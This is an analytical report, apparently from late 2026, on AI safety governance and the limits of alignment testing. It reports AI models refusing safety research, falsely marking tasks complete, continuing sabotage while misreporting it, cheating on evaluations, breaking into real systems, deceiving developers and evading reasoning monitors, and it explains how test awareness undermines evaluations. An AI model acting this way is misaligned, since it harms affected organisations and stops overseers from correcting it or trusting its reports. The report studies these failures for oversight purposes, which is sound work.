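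Leaving the final decision with the chair seems the better choice for a subject that changes this quickly. It does give a lot of responsibility to one person, and this chair has strong public views. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio argued that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. The main protection against bias is the range of people who comment. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of such warnings.

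### Criticisms and replies

The report's writers argued in October 2025 that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer. They therefore published updates. The first, that month, covered capabilities and risks, and the second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management.

The updates help, but the 2026 edition, which covers evidence published before December 2025, still shows the problem. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems had shown the behaviours relevant to loss of control only in rudimentary forms and in certain laboratory settings, and that the systems usually failed in basic ways or were caught. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and software. Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had broken into other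 organisations' systems during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. None of this met the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. But anyone still relying on the February edition by then would have had too mild a picture of what models do outside the laboratory.

Another criticism is that a text that has to be acceptable to so many people may hide how sharply they disagree. The writers can reply that the original rules require them to explain where and why experts differ, and that they state in their conclusion that contributors disagree about how severe the risks may become. This reply works well for the full text but less well for the executive summary.

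The United States did not support the 2026 edition, which is the most visible setback. A lawyer from the Commerce Department was on the panel in July 2025, but the final list of participating countries does not include the US. Bengio said the US had given feedback on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond when journalists asked why, so it is unclear whether the administration objected to the contents or to international reports in general.

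The scientific loss was fairly small, because researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT still helped write the report and the main American developers reviewed it. The political loss matters more, since the government with the most influence over those developers can now treat the findings as ones it never agreed to. But if the report had followed the climate panel's rules, American objections could have delayed or changed its summary.

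The second edition also covers less than the first. It concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as main topics. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) noted that discrimination now received only a brief mention. Bengio and colleagues intend their report to complement broader assessments, including that of the UN's scientific panel. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) records that the panel delivered its first report in the summer of 2026, in time for a meeting of all 193 UN member states in Geneva. Governments now have two official scientific accounts of AI to choose between.

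### The leaders' statement of September 2026

Governments can also agree on a text by writing it themselves. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, 22 political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched it. The other signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission.

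The statement fills about a page and contains no references, probabilities or competing views. The leaders declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". That is a political aim, and Bengio and colleagues had left open whether current methods could achieve it. The scientific report contains no policy recommendations, but the leaders made three demands. They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

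The two documents have different supporters. Only ten of the 20 countries whose leaders signed had a nominee on the report's panel. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Yet three of those four had nominees on the 2026 panel, and Britain provides much of the report's secretariat. Evidently a government may help assess the risks without wanting to sign a list of demands, and the report would probably have fewer supporters if it made recommendations.

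The statement isn't binding, and its first demand, for "mandatory" testing, doesn't make clear who would require the tests. The leaders addressed it to companies, but a company can't require its competitors to test, and no leader promised a law that would. Bengio and colleagues had also described the limits of testing before release in February. Independent evaluators with proper access would know more about a model than outsiders do now, but they would still face the evaluation gap.

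Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the proposed international institution as an excellent first step but wanted governments to go further. His demands in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026) include binding oversight and immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement. The leaders had not mentioned recursive self-improvement or called for a slowdown.

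## What can tests show about whether a model is aligned?

Governments could learn a good deal about what a model can do from mandatory testing of the kind the 22 leaders asked for, but they would learn less about whether it is aligned. Breaking into a simulated network once is enough to prove that a model can do it. But a model that behaves well in a thousand tests may still misbehave in the next one, or in a situation nobody thought to test. AISI's November 2025 post *Investigating models for misalignment* calls alignment testing "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring capabilities.

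### How an alignment test works

Testers give a model a task and an opportunity to disobey its instructions, then record everything it writes and does. They repeat this many times with different details. Reviewers then search the transcripts for misbehaviour. The scenario has to be realistic, since a model may behave better if the scenario looks like a test.

In November 2025 and April 2026, AISI published tests of whether AI models sabotage AI safety research. AI companies already use their models to help study and train later ones. A model that deliberately did this work badly could weaken its successors' safety training without the company noticing.

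*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the method. It covers the three Anthropic models from the November post (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5) and adds OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model played a research assistant inside a leading AI company. A second model, the examiner, wrote the human colleague's messages and made up the output of the computer tools. The examiner was always Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models being tested.

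The researchers varied four features of the scenarios: the aim of the research, the method, whether the work would change the model under test or a different one, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. In one combination, the model under test might have to write training data that would make a model with the same name less inclined to preserve itself. The model under test could sabotage the task by writing data too poor to have much effect.

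In most versions of the test, the examiner was instructed to get the model to sabotage the task without the user noticing. If the model refused, or remarked that this looked like a test, the examiner could rewind the conversation and try something else. One run could therefore contain several versions of the same conversation. A model that recognised the test in the first version but not the last counted as aware of the test by one measure and unaware by another. Souly and colleagues reported these measures separately.

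Another AI model then read the transcripts and flagged possible sabotage for people to check.

### What AISI found

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. The automated grader flagged a small share of runs, but people who reviewed a sample of these judged every one a false alarm. Usually the model had made a poor choice and given a reasonable justification for it. The researchers couldn't completely rule out sabotage in these cases, but thought it more likely that the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

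This check shows how often the grader raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses real sabotage. To measure that, the researchers would have needed confirmed examples of sabotage from their tests, and they had none. They acknowledged that this made the grader hard to tune.

The researchers did find many refusals. Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research. Sometimes they objected to its aim, arguing for example that self-preservation can be valid or that models should be able to report wrongdoing, and sometimes they objected to helping train themselves without human approval. When working alone, they sometimes marked a task as complete without attempting it, though they occasionally did it after a few automatic reminders. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help one of the researchers format descriptions of these scenarios, on the grounds that the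 research involved deception.

An open refusal is much less dangerous than hidden sabotage, because the user knows about it and can ask someone else. Some refusals may even seem commendable, but a developer who wanted the research done would not call them intended behaviour. A finding of "no sabotage" therefore shows much less than a finding of alignment would.

In April 2026 AISI published results for four newer Claude models in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. The evaluation now had 297 scenarios, and the model worked without human help in all of them. AISI again found no spontaneous sabotage. The two newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, also hardly ever refused.

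AISI had added a second test, in which the model took over a task where sabotage was already under way. The testers used a separate model to produce realistic records of sabotage, cut them off at various points, and gave them to the model under test as its own earlier work. The model could then report and correct the sabotage, or continue it. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

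Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing, and AISI did not know why. When it continued sabotage discussed in its earlier reasoning, what it told the user differed from its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

AISI considers this test less direct evidence than the other, since a model may never find itself halfway through an act of sabotage in real life. It could happen where several models share a project and one takes over another's work. Testers saw no sabotage from Mythos Preview when it began the work itself, but a fair amount when it took over work in which sabotage had already begun. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes this contrast as a troubling pattern.

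### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that testers run a model 300 times and see no failures. They cannot conclude that the failure rate is zero, but they can work out how high it could plausibly be. If the model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this chance at 5% gives the upper limit:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/300 = 1%

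If a model passes all *n* test runs and *n* is large, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%, because a model with a true failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 at most one time in twenty.

A 300-run test with no failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%, which would mean up to 10,000 failures a day if people use the system a million times a day. A model that fails once in every thousand uses would pass the same test about 74% of the time, and would then fail about 1,000 times a day at that level of use. To bring the upper bound down to one failure in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a failure.

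Some serious failures are much rarer than 1%. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which its models might have had internet access. The search found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 47,000. A 300-run test would have less than a 1% chance of catching a failure that rare. The search had missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

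The calculation also depends on the runs being independent. If testers run 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, they have only 30 independent observations and an upper bound of about 10%. The bound also doubles, to 2% for 300 independent clean runs, if the grader catches only half of all sabotage.

AISI's 297 scenarios would give a bound of about 1% if each were an independent draw from the tasks companies give their models, but AISI designed them to give models a reason to misbehave. This makes the clean result more reassuring about that type of situation but leaves other types untested. For the earlier tests, Souly and colleagues published rates without the total number of runs, so readers cannot calculate a bound.

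More runs would tighten the bound, but they would not close the evaluation gap. If the model behaves differently in real use, even three million clean runs would only show how it behaves in tests.

### When the model recognises the test

Test awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, creates exactly this problem. AISI has measured it in two ways.

The simpler way is to search the transcripts for unprompted mentions of a possible test. When Souly and colleagues allowed the models to reason before answering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned one in 36.3% of cases and the early version of Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. A mention is weak evidence that the model acted on the idea, because models often raised it and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. AISI found no mentions by GPT-5, but it couldn't read that model's full reasoning, as it could for the Anthropic models, so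 it may have missed some.

Testers can adjust the upper bound for runs in which the model mentions being tested. If it does so in 36% of 300 clean runs, a cautious tester might discard those and keep the other 192 or so, which raises the bound only slightly, from 1% to about 1.6%. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so nobody knows how many of the remaining runs to discard.

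For the other measure, the researchers showed models two transcripts, one from a test and one from AISI's own everyday use of Anthropic's coding assistant, and asked which was the test. When both involved ordinary coding tasks, the models did little better than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time. But they could reliably pick out the sabotage scenarios. In April AISI reported that all four of the newer models could do this too. These results show that models can spot some tests when asked, but not how often they notice them unasked.

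Souly and colleagues explain the difference by separating the environment from the task. They had made the environment convincing, with realistic tools and messages, but the task still looked suspicious because few real users ask a model to make its successor care less about survival.

This may matter less than it seems. Souly and colleagues argue that if a company really gave its models such tasks, the models might suspect a test then as well, and behave just as they do in the laboratory. The argument seems sound, but it requires the real tasks to resemble the test tasks, and a model that spent weeks on a real project might find much better evidence that the project was real.

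Models can also learn about their situation from the computer they are running on. In April 2026, AISI described putting an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed-off part of its research system. Despite some initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred who one of the operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that discovers it is inside a government testing body can guess that it is being tested, even if the wording of the task gives no sign of it.

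A model that believes it is in a simulation may also do something it would avoid in real life, much as people commit crimes in video games. This makes bad results harder to interpret, but it is not very reassuring, because the model may be wrong about where it is. In the four incidents that Anthropic examined, the models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the systems they broke into were real.

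### Is testing losing its value?

An OpenAI researcher argued in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* in September 2026 that reassuring test results will soon mean very little. The researcher notes that training gives models goals nobody intended, which they sometimes pursue by extreme means. The researcher expects developers to keep optimising models to seem aligned, so that scores on alignment tests rise as scores on other tests have. Models will also recognise testers' traps and behave well. Tests will therefore give good results whether or not the models are aligned, and today's models may be the most capable ones for which such results can be trusted. So the researcher thinks that developing AI more slowly and carefully will not be enough by itself.

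How strongly a passed test suggests that a model is aligned depends on how often a model that was only pretending would fail. Suppose that an aligned model would pass a certain test 99% of the time, and a pretender half the time. One pass then roughly doubles the odds that the model is aligned, and ten independent passes multiply them by more than 900. But if the pretender recognises nearly every test and passes 98% of the time, ten passes raise the odds by only about a tenth, even though the testers would have done the same work and have the same perfect record to publish.

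At present, models do show misaligned behavior in tests. AISI's September finding about unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra came from a simulation, though Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes that model as already highly aware of tests. The Japanese technology site ITmedia reports that Mythos 5 shut down a rival in a controlled Anthropic experiment in which several AI agents competed for resources in a shared workspace. AISI also caught agents taking unsanctioned action against real people during a routine cyber test in July.

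These cases show that testers can still find faults, which the OpenAI researcher does not really dispute. The researcher's own evidence that models develop unintended goals comes partly from AI agents that went out of control. But testers might miss faults in a model that was better at hiding them. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

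More hopefully, testers can make their tests more realistic. AISI began with Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, and found that the examiner model often invented implausibly convenient tools or gave obviously fake responses. So Souly and colleagues studied the messages that Anthropic's coding assistant exchanges with the company's servers and copied the assistant's tools and habits. In 74% of direct comparisons, Sonnet 4.5 judged the new version less test-like than the original. The models also mentioned less often that they were being tested.

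According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". In November, the company also advised developers to check automated graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty, and test how models behave over long conversations.

Making tests more realistic will probably keep them useful for a while, though Souly and colleagues expect more capable models to recognise their scenarios as tests more easily. The OpenAI researcher seems right that passing a test is becoming weaker evidence, but failing one is still strong evidence that something needs attention, which is reason enough to keep testing. AISI has never claimed to designate systems as safe, and wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that the science was too young for independent tests to do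 so.

Testers can also supplement their results with evidence from models in real use. In May 2026 AISI published a report on how people oversee AI systems today and how well that oversight is likely to work as models become more capable.

### Four claims of increasing strength

People can draw several conclusions from the same clean test, and some of them need far more evidence than others:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
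|---|---|
| "We saw no misbehaviour" | A full record of the scenarios, the number of runs and how reviewers judged them |
| "Misbehaviour is rare" | Many independent runs, an estimate of how much misbehaviour reviewers miss, and tests in which the model behaves as it does in real use |
| "The model is aligned" | Reasons to expect good behaviour in situations nobody has tested, including when the model believes that nobody is watching |
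| "The method will work on stronger models" | Success with several generations of models, and a reason to think it will continue when models are better at deceiving their testers |

AISI's results support the claim that it saw no sabotage, which is easily confused with the stronger claim that there was none. The government made the stronger claim in its press release on the Trends Report. In its April post, AISI first wrote that it "did not detect any instances" of spontaneous sabotage, but a few paragraphs later wrote that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 had spontaneously attempted any. It added that it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew about the test.

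The evidence that misbehaviour is rare is weaker, mainly because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Evidence from ordinary use helps because the situations are real. But a model that drafts emails all day gets few chances to sabotage safety research, so millions of uneventful conversations provide little evidence of what it would do if it had one.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned", despite some known problems. This opinion is informed by close work with the models, but no test or set of tests establishes it.

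Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues more systematically that the company's models were very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected their behaviour generally. The company based this conclusion on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it had trained the new models, and its alignment tests. It said that each of these showed only that such misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

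Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but these may not be. If models had been hiding misalignment in tests for some time, Anthropic's experience with earlier models would be misleading for the same reason as its tests of the new ones. The company lists as one of the report's limitations that test awareness may be more common than it believes. Its earlier statement that Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released is easier to defend, because it only compares one model with others.

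The claim about stronger models has the least support. Hubinger thinks well of current systems but remains very worried about future ones. Anthropic warns that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow larger, which would make past success a poor guide. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US institute from 2024 to 2026, is even more pessimistic. The summary of his lectures in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) says that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that no available remedy is reliable yet.

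### Low risk without proof of alignment

A model that is not aligned may still pose little risk if it cannot do much harm, so low risk does not show that a model is aligned. This distinction matters a great deal in the best-known outside review of Anthropic's August report.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

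People who hear only that independent experts agreed with Anthropic could mistake this for a finding that its models are aligned. The review was also fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it entirely on the internal version of the company's report. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version gave them a lower opinion of its monitoring than the published evidence would have. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

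In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. However, it found some of the supporting claims weak, and it based its conclusion partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", ITmedia reported.

An argument from limited capabilities has to be made again for every new model, and it gets harder to make each time. On 5 November, sixteen days after the misalignment review, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

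## Which measurements could show whether alignment is improving?

In 2025, AISI reported a clear trend in capabilities, with performance in some areas doubling every eight months. There is no comparable trend line for alignment that most experts accept. Several organisations publish relevant measurements, and some of these improved a lot in 2026, but they do not all show the same trend.

### Why there is no trend line

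Misbehaviour has no agreed unit of measurement, unlike cyber skill, which can be measured by the time a human expert would need for the same task. In summer 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet during an AISI test, and AISI declared one security incident. Agents had misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs of the task, taking 19 separate actions. The same events can therefore be counted as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions, or reported as a rate of 8% of runs, and none of these figures measures how serious the actions were.

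The tests also change along with the models. Developers retire a test once their models nearly always pass it, and write new ones when a model misbehaves in an unexpected way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, dropped two older tests of resistance to hidden instructions, raised the number of kinds of misalignment tracked from 6 to 11, and warned that some scores were not comparable with those in earlier cards. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests again. A fixed test would allow comparisons over many years, but it would cover only failures people already knew about, and newer models might have seen it in training.

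OpenAI partly addresses this by running the old and new models on the same new test. Economists build long-term price indexes in a similar way, comparing each year's basket of goods with the previous year's. But a series of good results on alignment could mean only that developers keep fixing the previous model's known faults.

Rare failures are another difficulty, because they matter most and tests seldom catch them. OpenAI had two models redo the final step of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, while another AI model simulated the computer's responses. A monitor graded any misbehaviour from 1 to 4. Grade 3 covers things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at this grade and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73, a difference too large to be chance. Grade 4 covers actions that form part of a broader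 misaligned plan, and neither model received any flags at this grade. By the 3/*n* rule, zero flags in 54,218 tasks means that either model's true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000, so one model could take such actions many times more often than the other without this test showing it.

### Cheating rates

The simplest measurement that could show improvement is how often models cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The models had to find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers by hacking into a simulated system while staying within set limits. Some searched the internet for the solution. Others attacked machines that were not part of the task, or probed the testing software for the answer. Every model tried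 to cheat some of the time without being prompted to.

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in 475 runs of each model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 9.1%. Chance could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models, because a rate of about 12% from 475 runs has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points either way. AISI also saw no clear trend as models became more capable, and concluded that training methods have a substantial influence on cheating. Companies may therefore be able to reduce cheating, but it will not necessarily fall as models improve at other things.

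AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor it used to find the cheating may have missed some. The models' own accounts were not much help. When asked, they said in fewer than half of cases that their cheating was wrong, and they often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. If a later model hid its cheating better, the measured rate would fall even if it cheated just as often.

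The rate also doesn't reflect how serious the cheating is. A run in which a model searches the web for the answer counts the same as one in which it tries to break into AISI's testing infrastructure. One model attempted such a break-in by running code on an outside service, during a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI warned that cheating could become more harmful as models improve, even if it didn't become more frequent.

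In early December 2026 the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that covers more companies. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

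If each scenario counts equally, a model could score 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others. To score 62.8%, it would have to cheat on at least 16 of the 25. Even the lowest rate could matter, since Gray Swan notes that agents encounter such opportunities many times a day. At 50 opportunities a day, a model that cheated 0.8% of the time would cheat about once every two and a half days.

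Gray Swan's results cover only one point in time, so they cannot yet show a trend. A chart of alignment over time should show the worst-behaved of the widely used models as well as the best. For capabilities, it makes sense to plot only the best model, as AISI does, because a danger exists as soon as one model can cause it. The best-behaved model is less reassuring, because people also use the others. Gray Swan's best scores could approach zero while many people still used models that cheat half the time.

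The ranking also depends on the test. Cheating is one of 17 benchmarks in the tracker. Two newer Google models ranked highest on another, which measures resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what a model reads. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls its findings, though it has also developed new benchmarks with Nvidia, one of the companies it ranks. Its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". That would be welcome if companies trained their models to be more honest in general, but scores would improve faster than behaviour if they trained them on situations very similar to these 25.

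### Unsanctioned actions in simulations

In September, AISI published a comparison that tested whether AI models would attack outside software projects to solve a hacking task. The newest model did worst. The institute based its simulation on real cases in which models had tampered with open-source software. Each model gets a difficult task that earlier attempts have failed to solve, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Other AI models generate the responses from every website and tool, so no real systems are attacked.

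GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

These results may show a steady deterioration over three models, but they may also reflect growing capability. Completing an attack takes skill, so GPT-5.5's perfect score could mean that it would not attack or that it could not finish. More capable models could complete attacks more often even if they were no more inclined to attack. Publishing the number of attempts alongside the number of completed attacks would help to separate inclination from ability.

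The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. In an earlier AISI result that OpenAI included in its system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the task did not mention internet access. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked in only 2 of 500. This 30-fold drop is much larger than the gap between Astra and Sol. The 12% and the later 29.2% probably come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting. The simulation therefore mostly measures what a model does when nobody has made clear what it may do, which is still useful because real users often leave this unclear.

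Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It got an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A test that counted only requests for permission would have ranked Astra as the best behaved of the three. According to Help Net Security, AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

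### Two models, six tests

Testers have compared Sol and Astra in several other ways. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined Astra for OpenAI before its release and gave it a simulated research task in which a model could falsify data. OpenAI ran its own tests, some of them at the models' highest reasoning setting. Lower figures are better in every row:

| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
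|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target during very hard hacking tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier at work | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office software | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a serious flag in replayed coding work | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
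| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did better on five of the six tests, often by a wide margin, and OpenAI concluded that it was better aligned than Sol. This is probably right for typical behaviour. The tests cover quite different kinds of work, and OpenAI wrote some of them after it had finished training Astra, so the model could not have learned those tests directly.

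The top and bottom rows are harder to reconcile. In both, the model faces a very hard hacking task and could take a forbidden shortcut, yet the two models rank in opposite order. OpenAI penalises cheating during training, though it did not build training exercises for the test in the top row. Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of target OpenAI planted without learning to respect limits in general. OpenAI cautioned that a rate of zero on this test did not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

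Astra was also more aware of being tested, mentioning it in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI also found that Astra put less incriminating information in its written reasoning than Sol did, and could sometimes evade monitors when told to try. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* calls a model that misbehaves less but hides it better "exactly the scary combination".

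Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol. If it misbehaved just as often, the monitor must have caught a share of its misbehaviour only 47% as large as the share it caught for Sol. That would be a big drop for acts as conspicuous as deleting someone's data, and OpenAI found that the monitor can usually detect highly destructive actions even without seeing a model's reasoning. However, OpenAI judged the replayed tasks by the models' written reasoning, where Astra reveals less. Concealment may therefore explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

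### Counting real incidents

Real incidents don't depend on a tester's ability to invent a convincing scenario. In September, for instance, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. But the number of incidents on record depends on how many people notice and report, as an invented example shows:

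| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occur | 100 | 60 |
| Share detected | 20% | 60% |
| Incidents recorded | 20 | 36 |

The recorded number rises by 80% while the true number falls by 40%. A journalist who saw only the bottom row would reasonably write that AI was getting out of hand. The opposite error is more dangerous. If incidents rose from 100 to 150 while the detection rate fell from 20% to 10%, the recorded number would drop from 20 to 15, and ministers might relax just as models were misbehaving more often and hiding it better.

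Detection is probably improving at the moment. Anthropic found its first three break-ins only by reviewing old test runs, and The Indian Express reported that it disclosed them shortly after OpenAI had revealed an incident. Without that review, the three incidents would be missing from the public record. In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced changes to British law that would cover the identification and reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If Parliament passes them, the number of recorded incidents will probably rise in the first year, regardless of whether the models become safer.

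Three American agencies, including CAISI under its new name, have at least proposed a definition of a control incident. Their guidance of 16 October, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, defines it as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by their operator. The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example with hidden instructions, which keeps most misuse out of the count. But developers share information about incidents voluntarily, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes, so a company that reports its incidents will look worse than one that doesn't.

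Public databases use looser criteria. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, covers a model release that had not led to any reported harm. Because the monitor includes entries like this, its total can't be used as a count of failures.

Investigators can estimate how many incidents they have missed by having two teams search separately, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 24 incidents and the other finds 20, with 8 in common, for a total of 36. The second team found 8 of the first team's 24, or a third. If it also found a third of all incidents, there were about 60, and the two teams missed about 24. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for both teams to spot, which is likely when AI agents hide what they did.

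A count of incidents also needs to be compared with how much people use agents. If use tripled and incidents doubled, each use would be safer on average, but the total harm would probably have grown. A minister would need to know both the risk per use and the total harm.

### Grading the companies

Some organisations grade developers instead of models. In the best-known example, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and openness. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

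These grades are weak evidence of how models behave, because a company can raise its grade by publishing a better policy without changing its models. A secretive company with a well-behaved model might also get a poor grade. The institute that runs the index campaigns for tighter limits on AI, which gives companies with poor grades an easy excuse to dismiss them.

AISI's October 2026 paper is also about what companies do. It covers technical best practice and how the institute will work with industry. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the paper as guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate models. Shared testing practices would make results from different companies easier to compare, so the paper could eventually help with measuring alignment. But counting the companies that adopt a practice would only measure adoption,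 and their models might still misbehave.

### Why effort and safeguards are poor measures

Governments often cite their spending. AISI leads the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. By 19 February 2026, the fund had chosen 60 projects in its first round and raised £27 million in total, some of it from AI companies. This funding is good evidence that the British government takes alignment seriously, but it does not show that any model is better aligned. The research may take years, some of it will fail, and developers may not use what works. Funding can also rise because the problem is getting worse.

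The number of research papers also doesn't show whether alignment is improving. AISI's December report on monitoring adds to the count, but its main finding was that AI agents are becoming harder to monitor in many respects.

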